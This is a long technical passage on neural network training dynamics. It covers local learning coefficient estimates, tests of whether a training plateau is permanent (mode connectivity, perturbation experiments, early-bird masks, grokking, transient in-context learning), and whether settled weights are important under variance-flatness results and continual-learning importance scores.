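The sampler's settings can ruin an estimate. The estimate blows up if the steps are too large, and doesn't converge before the walk ends if they are too small. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the walk moves away to a region with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so it helps to plot the running estimate at several checkpoints. For their language model, they used 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took around 200 GPU hours in total.

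The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues measure the slope against the logarithm of the training step. A slope of exactly zero is zero whether it is measured against the step or its logarithm, but a nearly flat stretch may count as a plateau on only one of the two scales.

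A more basic problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and checkpoints saved during training are rarely at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a straight slope with no curvature at all. The walk drifts downhill, so its average loss is lower than the loss at the checkpoint, and the estimate is

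$$\hat\lambda = -t^2h^2|g|^2,$$

where $h$ is the radius to which the pull confines the walk. With $t = 100$, $h = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 0.05, this is −0.25, though an LLC can't be negative. As the gradient shrinks later in training, this error shrinks as well, and the estimate rises even if nothing else about the loss has changed.

Cai starts from an alternative that multiplies the variance of the loss along the walk by $t^2$. This also gives 1/2 for $w^2$ and doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. But measuring the loss on minibatches adds noise to the variance. To correct for this, Cai measures the loss several times at the same weights, estimates the noise from how much the measurements differ, and subtracts it. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100,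 the uncorrected value fell in all five runs, as if the networks were becoming simpler. The corrected value dipped in the middle of training and then rose.

This result shows that measurement noise can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. The 77.5% figure doesn't apply to the transformer studies, which average the loss along the walk instead of taking its variance, so noise that is zero on average mostly cancels out. Cai's correction doesn't remove the effect of a slope, which now adds $t^2h^2|g|^2$ instead of subtracting it.

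Despite the worry about minima, Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull was strong enough, though they consider the reason an open problem. Chen and Murfet (2025) offer an explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the statistics of text down into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates barely respond to patterns below some threshold. The setting $t$ affects where that threshold lies. A checkpoint might therefore be near a minimum for a simplified version of the data with only the stronger patterns, and the estimate would describe that version.

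If this is right, the network may still be learning patterns too weak for the chosen resolution even when the LLC has plateaued. Wang and colleagues are cautious about the estimated values because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. They expect the ranking of two heads to be correct more often than the values.

### Whether the LLC can predict anything

Barez and colleagues object that the evidence for the LLC is mostly retrospective. Researchers find the plateaus after training and then look for changes that line up with them. With many behaviors and components to examine, some are likely to change near the boundary of any given plateau. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

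Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, go some way toward answering this. They start from a result about Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs all possible settings of the weights according to how well they explain $n$ examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the region with the lowest value of

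$$nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 100. The complex solution wins once $0.01n$ exceeds $90\log n$, which happens at about 104,000 examples. The learner therefore switches abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one.

Elliott and colleagues extended this result to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward. They predicted that ordinary training would also move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They then trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it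 headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC jumped.

The theory came before the experiment here, so the result is better evidence than matching plateaus to known events. But the theory predicts only the order of the stages, not the timing of each transition. It also doesn't fully explain the long falls in LLC that Hoogland and colleagues observed, although a lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the quantity above. Someone watching a training run still has no way to tell the final plateau from one that comes before another change. A convincing test would fix the sampler settings and the definition of a plateau in advance, compute the LLC during a new run, and record a prediction at each plateau before training continues.

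## Testing whether a plateau will last

A flat curve shows that the measured quantity isn't changing now. To find out whether it is fixed, researchers copy the network, disturb the copies and keep training them. These tests can show that the outcome of training is already determined, which is different from showing that a part has reached its final state.

### Training two copies from the same checkpoint

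The standard test is instability analysis, which Frankle and colleagues ran on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. It compares two copies of a network, each trained with its own data order and its own random distortions of the training images. After training, Frankle and colleagues mixed the two final sets of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in 30 different proportions and measured the error of each mixture.

The result is the height of the barrier between the copies:

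$$\max_{\alpha}\; E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big),$$

where $E$ is the error and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If both copies end with an error of 8% and the worst mixture has 9%, the barrier is 1 percentage point. That is below the limit of 2 points, so the network counts as stable from the copying step on. Two networks without a barrier between them are called linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues averaged the barrier over three random initializations with three runs each.

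| Network | Stable from | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% of training | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

All four networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were at that point closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. So passing the test doesn't mean that training could stop, or that any layer has finished training.

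Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the result by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning-rate schedule after copying ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained every copy for the full number of steps. The barriers were the same as before.

Simpler comparisons would not have shown the change. The distance between the copies' final weights shrank gradually as the copies were made later in training, with no visible break where the barrier disappeared. Two copies of ResNet-20 made at the stable point still ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels in all of training. The number of images that the copies classified differently didn't track the barrier either. Copies in the same region can therefore give different answers to individual inputs, so anyone who cares about a specific behavior has to test it separately.

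Whether a network counts as stable also depends on which data is used to measure its error. Inception-v3 became stable when judged by its error on new images, but not at any step tested when judged by its error on the training images.

### How large a disturbance the network can withstand

Different data orders disturb the copies at every step, so instability analysis can't separate the effect of an early disturbance from that of a later one. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem by making a one-time change and otherwise training the two copies identically. Without the change, the copies came out exactly the same.

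The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation adds the gradient of one extra minibatch, and a Gaussian perturbation adds random noise in all directions. A 1% perturbation of either kind is about 1% as long as the network's initial weight vector. The barrier here is the rise in training loss along the line between the final networks, measured at 11 points.

In ResNet-20, a batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. So did the single-weight change, even though it was smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% produced a barrier.

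At the start of training, random noise and an extra gradient step of the same size both led to large barriers, so the direction of the change hardly mattered. Later, the network withstood the noise better than the gradient step. A test that uses only random noise could therefore make a network look more settled than it is.

Reordering units can create a barrier by itself, as in the two-unit example, so Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would remove the barriers between the copies, but they didn't find one. Their matching algorithm may have missed a better reordering, but the copies' internal representations differed more when the barriers were higher, which also suggests that the networks had learned different things.

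A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even combined they didn't remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start of training. Adam made training less stable. The paper's main text reports that larger minibatches help and weight decay hurts, but an appendix reports the reverse.

To measure the stability of pretrained networks, Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they fine-tuned from a late checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning gave barriers of 0.00. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining was much less stable, and more like training from scratch.

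The weights of these pretrained copies still moved apart, but the final distance hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. In the first experiment, a perturbation of 0.001% left the final weights 39.4 units apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. There was no barrier between the copies despite this large distance.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint had the highest barriers, meaning it was the least stable. OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on math problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. Among four pretrained vision transformers, the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it. A network's stability during pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning, so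 the test has to use the data and settings of the training that will follow.

### A small network whose weights never settle

Two nearly identical copies of a network can diverge during training even without minibatch noise. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 weights and biases to classify irises into three species using four measurements of each flower. They used all 120 training examples at every step, so nothing in the training was random. They made 20 copies of each starting network, shifting every weight by at most $10^{-8}$.

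At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss curves of all the copies coincided. The distance between their weights rose and fell irregularly at first and then kept growing slowly. Shifts from $10^{-2}$ down to $10^{-14}$ gave the same pattern. This suggests that the copies were not heading for different minima, because a small enough shift should have kept them together if they were.

Danovski and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the loss function. Suppose a network classifies an example correctly by a margin $w$, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. The slope of the loss is $-0.0067$ at $w=5$ and $-0.000045$ at $w=10$, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and two weight vectors that point in slightly different directions move apart as they get longer. The researchers had first suspected aimless drift along directions that don't affect the loss, but a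 drifting weight should travel a long way in total and end up near where it started, and they found no weights like that.

When the shift was made after 4,000 passes through the data, however, the distance usually stayed flat, or dropped sharply and then shrank very slowly, though it occasionally grew. Uneven curvature would produce the drop and the slow decline. At this learning rate, 1,000 steps almost eliminate a displacement along a direction with a curvature of 1, but leave 99% of a displacement along a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

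So the weights of even this tiny network never settled, although there was no noise and the loss fell smoothly. At a learning rate of 1, copies separated exponentially early in training, at an average rate of about 0.33 per step, which multiplies a gap by 100 million in 56 steps. The network still learned the task. A network with about 50,000 weights, trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, showed a similar slow separation at low learning rates.

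Danovski and colleagues didn't measure barriers, so their copies may all have stayed in one region. Their result is a good reason not to use weight distance to test whether the outcome is fixed. Equal losses aren't a good test either, because copies in different regions can have the same loss.

### Choices that settle before the weights do

A ranking of the weights can stop changing while the weights keep moving. You, Li and colleagues (2019) found this in *Drawing early-bird tickets* when they looked at which parts of an image classifier would be pruned, or deleted to make the network smaller. The word "tickets" in the title comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could reach full accuracy if trained alone.

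Each channel of these networks (a set of units that detects one pattern across the image) has a scaling factor. You et al. ranked the channels by this factor after every pass through the data and marked the lowest-ranked ones for removal. The resulting list of kept and removed channels is the mask. If four channels have factors of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and half of them must be removed, the mask keeps the first two. If the factors later change to 0.5, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.02, the mask stays the same because the first two are still the largest.

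The test compares each mask with the previous one. The mask counts as settled when the normalized difference has stayed below 0.1 for five passes in a row. On CIFAR-100, this happened between passes 9 and 31 of 160, depending on the network and how much of it was to be removed.

You and colleagues then removed half of the channels, using masks from different times, and trained what was left.

| Network and data | Mask from pass 10 | Mask from pass 20 | Mask from the end |
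|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The early masks were at least as good as the final ones, so a usable choice of channels exists early on. But the differences in accuracy suggest that the early and final masks aren't the same. The masks nearly stopped changing only after pass 80, when the learning rate also dropped tenfold, so that drop may explain the second plateau.

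Comparing only successive masks can also miss a complete turnover in which channels are kept. Suppose half the channels are kept and 5% of all channels, chosen at random, switch status at every pass. Successive masks then differ by only 0.05, which satisfies the test. After 20 passes, however, the mask differs from the original in about 44% of the channels, close to the 50% expected for two unrelated masks. You et al. also compared masks from distant passes and found only mild changes after about pass 10, so this doesn't seem to have happened in their runs. Anyone who uses the test on a new network should repeat that comparison.

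*Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) reports that other researchers have since used the mask test on generative models and graph networks. *When to Prune?* uses a related test on ImageNet, starting to prune once the structure of the best subnetwork stabilizes. This worked as well as trying many starting times and took a small fraction of the computation.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly early on, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly learns to generalize. Grokking is especially prominent in tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a limit. With a limit of 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. The network sees some of the possible sums during training and has to work out the rest.

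Training accuracy is already perfect during the plateau, and test accuracy stays flat and low until it jumps, so neither suggests that more training would change anything. Training a second copy wouldn't help either if both copies stopped before the jump, because they would agree with each other even though both were about to change.

Measures of the network's internal workings did change during the plateau. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and others worked out the algorithm that a small transformer used for modular addition. Nanda's group then built measures of how far the algorithm had formed, and these changed well before test accuracy did. But they had to analyze the finished network before they could build the measures, so nobody could have used them during a first training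 run.

The local learning coefficient can be estimated without knowing the network's algorithm. In small networks, Cullen and colleagues found that estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalization. They attribute this to a move from a memorizing solution to a simpler, generalizing one that fits the training data about equally well. The theory predicts which solution is preferred, but not when the network will switch.

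If such an internal measure is still changing, that is a good reason to keep training. But it is weak evidence that performance will jump, because internal measures also change in networks whose performance never changes again. For example, Bayazit and colleagues found features replacing each other long after accuracy had leveled off.

### An ability that faded

A plateau can also end with the network losing an ability. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout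 training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

Either strategy gives the right answer during training, so training accuracy can't show which one the network uses. Singh and colleagues used two tests to tell them apart. The first gave characters random new labels in every sequence, so memorized labels didn't help. The second left the character the network had to label out of the examples, so there was no correct label to copy.

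In the main experiment, accuracy on the first test rose, peaked and then fell. Accuracy on the second test rose slowly while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, a hundred times as long.

An observer could not have detected the decline from training accuracy, and could have detected it from the first test alone only after it had begun. The slow rise on the second test was the most useful sign because it showed that a competing strategy was developing. The falling training loss showed only that the network was still learning something.

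Repeating the run wouldn't have given a warning in time. Singh and colleagues used two random seeds per experiment, and the two runs behaved alike. Both later lost the ability, but their close agreement at the peak might have suggested that it would last.

Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more characters, or making some much more common than others, slowed or delayed it, but if the imbalance was extreme, the network never learned to use the examples. Penalizing large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least up to a certain penalty strength. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning persisted when the examples in the context matched the one to be labeled. These experiments show that an ability can disappear while the loss improves, but they used small networks and artificial data, so they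 can't show how often large language models lose abilities this way.

### A procedure

No published test covers both the outcome of training and the state of a single part. The following procedure combines the methods above, and its thresholds are starting points.

1. **Decide what has to stay the same.** Choose a measure for the part, such as the similarity of a layer's activations to those at step $t$, and a tolerance. Add a direct test of any behavior that matters, and a test of any rival strategy that could replace it. Choose how long the plateau has to last.

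2. **Save everything at step $t$.** The copies need everything required to restart training, not only the weights. First train two copies with no disturbance. If they differ at the end, the hardware is adding noise, and that difference is the baseline for everything else.

3. **Train copies on different data orders.** Three is a reasonable minimum for a first look. If each copy had a 30% chance of ending up somewhere else, three copies would still all agree 34% of the time, and ten would agree only 3% of the time. Each copy made 20% of the way through training costs 80% of a full run, so it may be necessary to use a smaller model.

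4. **Disturb other copies once.** Keep their data order the same and try changes of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the initial weight scale, using both extra gradient steps and random noise. Disturb the part itself in some copies and the rest of the network in others, because a layer's activations also depend on the layers before it.

5. **Measure the barriers.** Mix the final weights of each pair of copies in at least 11 proportions. A rise in error of less than 2 percentage points for every pair means that the outcome is fixed against disturbances of that size. For a single layer, mix only that layer's weights and take the others from one copy. Then put the layer's untrained weights in the same place. If the error doesn't rise then either, the network doesn't depend on that layer's weights enough for the test to mean anything. A barrier is harder to interpret, since the layer may simply not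 fit the other copy's layers.

6. **Check the part throughout, not only at the end.** The part counts as fixed if its measure stays within the tolerance in every copy, the barriers are low and the behavior tests hold steady. If the barriers are low but the part is still changing, only the outcome is fixed.

7. **Run at least one copy well past the planned end, without lowering the learning rate further.** A falling learning rate can create a plateau by itself. State the result together with its limits, for example "fixed from step 50,000 to step 500,000, against new data orders and single changes of up to 1%".

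## Whether settled parts are important parts

A test that shows a part has stopped changing for good does not show that the network needs that part. Even in a network with two weights, being settled and being important can be related in opposite ways.

### Two weights

Suppose the loss is the sum of two bowl-shaped terms, one for each of two weights. The curvature is 10 along weight $a$ and 0.01 along weight $b$. Each weight starts at a distance of 1 from its minimum, and plain gradient descent without noise updates both with a learning rate of 0.01.

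The gradient is the curvature times the distance, so it starts at 10 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$. If a weight counts as settled once its gradient is below 0.05, $b$ counts as settled at step 0, before it has moved. It then closes only 0.01% of the remaining distance at each step and takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway. Weight $a$ closes 10% of its remaining distance at each step and counts as settled after 51 steps.

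Once both weights are at their minima, moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.05$, while moving $b$ by the same amount raises it by 0.00005. So $b$, which passed first, matters a thousand times less than $a$. Once both have passed, their small gradients don't show which one matters more.

A rule based on each weight's distance from its final value reverses the order. That distance falls to 1% of its starting size after 44 steps for $a$, the important weight, and after about 46,000 for $b$. The intuition that essential parts settle early is partly right, because gradient descent converges sooner in steep directions. Unlike the gradient rule, though, this rule requires knowing where each weight will end up.

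The ranking also depends on whether we nudge the weights or remove them. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which raises the loss by $\tfrac12 h w^2$ for a weight with curvature $h$ and final value $w$. If $a$ ends at 0.1 and $b$ at 10, removing $a$ raises the loss by 0.05 and removing $b$ raises it by 0.5. By this measure $b$ is ten times more important than $a$, although $a$ is a thousand times more important when we nudge both weights by the same amount.

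Many pruning methods use only $w$, deleting the smallest weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether size indicates importance in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* by removing weights one at a time from image classifiers. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal hurt accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because removing one weight often changes no test answers, leaving many weights tied in the ranking. However, disturbing the largest 10% together did far more harm than disturbing random weights. Size is therefore a fair guide to the importance of a group of weights but a poor one for a single weight. Using size to measure importance is also risky in studies of settling, because bf16 rounding makes large weights appear to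 move less than small ones.

### Adding noise

With minibatch noise, the weights never stop moving, so the natural question is which of them moves less. Each step multiplies a weight's distance from its minimum by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. In the long run the weight's variance $V$ stays the same from step to step:

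$$V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h}.$$

Curvature appears in the denominator, which suggests that important weights stay closer to their minima. But the noise may depend on curvature too.

| Variance of the gradient noise | Variance of $a$ (curvature 10) | Variance of $b$ (curvature 0.01) | Which weight looks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
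| 1 for both weights | 0.0005 | 0.5 | The important one |
| Equal to the curvature | 0.005 | 0.005 | Neither more than the other |
| Equal to the curvature squared | 0.05 | 0.00005 | The unimportant one |

The answer also depends on the timescale. In the middle row, both weights wander equally far in the long run, but the updates to $a$ are about 32 times as large because its noise is stronger. Also, $a$ goes back and forth quickly, while $b$ needs thousands of steps to cover its range. So $b$ would look settled if we judged by the size of single updates or compared two checkpoints a few steps apart.

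Adam changes the result again because it scales each update by recent gradients, which are mostly noise near a minimum. The variance becomes roughly $\eta\sigma/(2h)$. With noise variance equal to the curvature, that gives 0.0016 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$. For the same loss and noise, the two weights look alike under SGD, but the important one, $a$, looks settled under Adam.

### Stillness and flatness in trained networks

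A common approximation is that gradient noise near a minimum is roughly proportional to curvature. If so, the weights of real networks should wander equally far in every direction, as in the middle row of the table.

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, got a result closer to the last row. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits until its loss changed only slowly, then tracked the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers for ten more passes through the data. They measured flatness along each principal component of this movement as the width of the region where the loss stayed below about 2.7 times its value at the solution.

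The weights varied least in the flattest directions. Variance fell roughly as the fourth power of flatness, so a valley twice as wide had about one-sixteenth of the variance. In a physical system at a fixed temperature, by contrast, a wider valley would allow more movement. The only exception was the first direction, along which the weights drifted steadily because the network's confidence in its answers kept increasing.

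Feng and Tu attribute the pattern to minibatch noise. Each minibatch has its own loss surface, with its minimum in a slightly different place. Where these surfaces are steep, the same shift in the minimum produces larger gradients, so the random pushes are stronger. Their theory predicts the direction of the pattern correctly, but it predicts a dependence on only the second power of flatness, which is weaker than the one observed.

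If this pattern holds generally, settled parts tend to be unimportant, at least when importance means sensitivity to small changes. Later studies disagree about what causes the pattern and even about whether it exists.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that principal component analysis exaggerates the effect. They simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions with the same curvature and noise in every direction. Over 12,000 steps, the principal components appeared to have very different variances, because the analysis selects whichever directions happened to vary most. In one layer of a small image classifier, they avoided this problem by measuring variance along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are directions of known curvature. Variance then rose in proportion to curvature, whereas with principal components it rose as about the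 1.5th power of curvature.

So part of the effect survives the correction. Kühn and Rosenow trace it to the fact that SGD usually shows the network every example once per pass. If the weights barely move during a pass, the noise over that pass adds up to zero, so a push one way tends to be followed by a push back. This makes little difference in a steep direction, because the gradient has already undone the first push. In a flat direction, the cancellation keeps pushes from building up over many passes.

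The boundary between the two kinds of direction lies at a curvature of

$$h_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta M},$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum setting and $M$ the number of minibatches per pass. Above it, variance is level. Below it, variance is proportional to curvature. In their network, with $\beta = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.0007$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the boundary is about 0.43, and only 35 of roughly 137,000 directions were steeper. When Kühn and Rosenow drew each minibatch from the full dataset instead, so that examples could repeat within a pass, the variance stayed level over a much wider range of curvatures. That is good evidence for their explanation. A language model that sees most of its text only once should have little cancellation of this kind, so the result may not carry over.

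Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived the inverse relation in a different way. In their simplified model, the relation appears with two linear layers but not with one, because each layer's weights affect how the loss depends on the other's. They mostly drew minibatches with replacement, so cancellation within a pass can't be the only possible cause. They also point out that in a linear network with enough weights to fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the solution, so the noise disappears and all the weights stop, whether they matter or not.

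In *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that the loss is the wrong quantity to compare with physical energy. They construct another function of the weights for which the ordinary relation holds, so the weights move more where the function is flatter. That may resolve the puzzle for physicists, but the loss is still the right measure here because damage to a network is a rise in its loss.

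Their simulations didn't reproduce the inverse relation. But they inferred the curvature from the measured noise and variance, using an equation that assumes each step's noise is independent of the last. If the noise instead cancels out over a pass through the data, the weights move little and this method overestimates the curvature. The failure to find the relation is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems.

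The best-supported reading is that a lack of movement is a poor guide to curvature in the steepest directions, but that in other directions it is associated with flatness in networks trained with SGD over repeated passes through the data. None of the studies in this dispute tested Adam, and their results are about directions that combine many weights.

Flat directions can matter a great deal. Kühn and Rosenow deleted the part of their network's weight vector that lay along the steepest directions. Deleting the 35 directions above the boundary cut test accuracy from 63% to 54%, and deleting 5,000 cut it to 44%. Accuracy fell to chance, 10%, only after about 7,000. The last couple of thousand were far flatter than the first 35, but the weight vector had unusually large components along some of them. Removing a component can do damage where a nudge would do little, because $w$ can be large even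 when $h$ is small.

### Importance scores from training

Researchers who study continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, use importance scores to decide which weights to protect. Their usual method adds a penalty to the loss on the new task,

$$c\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ and $c$ sets the overall strength.

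James Kirkpatrick and others at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It scores each weight by its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. This entry is an average squared gradient. If the network's predictions match the true label probabilities, the Fisher information equals the Hessian, so the scores in the two-weight example would be 10 and 0.01.

EWC looks only at the end of training. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, uses the whole run. At each step, it multiplies a weight's gradient by the weight's update, which gives the weight's share of the change in loss. It adds up these shares and divides by the squared distance the weight has moved:

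$$\omega_i = \frac{-\sum_t g_{i,t}\,\Delta_{i,t}}{(\theta_{i,\text{end}}-\theta_{i,\text{start}})^2 + \xi}.$$

On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, a weight that travels a distance $d$ to its minimum lowers the loss by $\tfrac12 h d^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ leaves half the curvature, so the complete run gives scores close to 5 and 0.005 if the damping constant $\xi$ is tiny.

The damping constant $\xi$ prevents inflated scores for weights that have barely moved. After 51 steps, $b$ has moved 0.5% of the way to its minimum and lowered the loss by 0.00005. Without damping, its score would be about 2, almost 400 times too high. With $\xi = 0.1$, the score is 0.0005. But damping also gives a low score to any weight that starts near its minimum. If $a$ had started exactly at its minimum, noise-free training would give it a score of zero, even though moving it by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.05.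 In fine-tuning, many weights start close to good values, so using this score nearly amounts to assuming that weights that don't move are unimportant.

Memory aware synapses, a 2018 method by Rahaf Aljundi and others, measures how much the output changes when each weight changes. In one version, a weight's score is the average absolute derivative of the squared length of the output probability vector with respect to that weight.

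These three scores have different rationales, but Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that they measure nearly the same thing. Synaptic intelligence does so because of a bias. It uses the same minibatch for the gradient and the update, so the noise in one multiplies the same noise in the other. With a true gradient $g$, noise $\sigma_t$ and a learning rate of 1, each step should contribute $g(g+\sigma_t)$ but contributes $(g+\sigma_t)^2$. On average, this adds the noise variance at every step, even for a weight with no net movement.

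This bias was five to six times larger than the intended part of the score. Benzing then used an independent second minibatch to separate the bias from the intended part, and tested each on two sequences of image-classification tasks.

| Importance score | Average accuracy, scrambled digits | Average accuracy, small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Only the bias | 97.2% | 75.1% |
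| Without the bias | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Memory aware synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The method works because it measures gradient noise. Under Adam, the accumulated bias is roughly proportional to the square root of the average squared gradient, which approximates the square root of the Fisher information. Larger minibatches have less noise, and with minibatches of 2,048 the method's accuracy on the photographs fell to 70.0%. Benzing designed a replacement that approximates the Fisher information directly, and more accurately for large minibatches. It kept an accuracy of 74.4%.

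Memory aware synapses also approximates the square root of the Fisher information, because it averages the absolute size of a gradient, while the Fisher information averages its square. Taking the root shrinks the ratio between $a$ and $b$ from 1,000 to about 32 but keeps their order. Accuracy hardly changed, so a good ranking may be enough to protect old tasks.

The way the EWC score is calculated can affect how well it works. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of computing it on a sequence of photograph-classification tasks. The exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, and a version that used only 500 examples gave 84.6%. Squaring the summed gradient of a whole minibatch, as popular software libraries do, gave 83.4%. On an easier set of tasks, this method also needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger. All five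 were far better than no protection, which gave 69.5%.

All three importance scores are high for a weight whose gradients on single examples or minibatches are large, even when those gradients average out to zero. A rule that treats a weight as settled once its minibatch gradients become small therefore tends to select the weights with the lowest importance scores.

### Credit for learning

Loss change allocation (LCA) computes the same running sum as synaptic intelligence, without the division or the bias. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computes the gradient on the full training set at several points within each step, so the weights' shares add up to the actual change in loss with an error below 1%. A negative share means the weight's movement lowered the loss. The method is slow, and the paper applies it only to small image classifiers.

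In a typical step, barely more than half of the weights helped (50.7% on average for ResNet-20 trained with SGD). Nearly every weight helped about half the time, so no small group did most of the helping. The average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. A weight's share over a short window is therefore mostly noise.

Over ten runs of ResNet-20, changes to the weights in the first and last layers consistently raised the loss, while changes in all the other layers lowered it. Lan and colleagues suspect that the first and last layers oscillate slightly out of step with the rest. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights improved the training loss.

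The last layer is still important, because the network can't make predictions without it. LCA measures how much a part's movement contributed to learning, and that contribution can be zero for a part that started out good enough.

| Score | $a$ and $b$ after full training | $a$ if it starts at its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, if Fisher information equals curvature | 10 and 0.01 | 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence, without noise or damping | 5 and 0.005 | Undefined (0 with damping) |
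| Memory aware synapses, as the root of EWC's score | 3.2 and 0.1 | 3.2 |
| LCA | −5 and −0.005 | 0 |

### Resetting weights and layers

A more direct experiment is to return part of a trained network to an earlier state and measure how much accuracy falls. In 2019, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer did this by resetting one layer at a time to its initial weights. Accuracy fell sharply for some layers and very little for others. The size of the drop had no obvious correlation with how far the layer's weights had moved during training.

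Resetting a layer to its initial weights is a poor test of whether an unchanged layer matters, because the reset does nothing, however much the network depends on the layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer also tried replacing a layer's weights with new random ones, which is a better test of dependence. If the new weights ruin the network and the initial ones don't, the network depends on the layer but not on the changes that training made to it.

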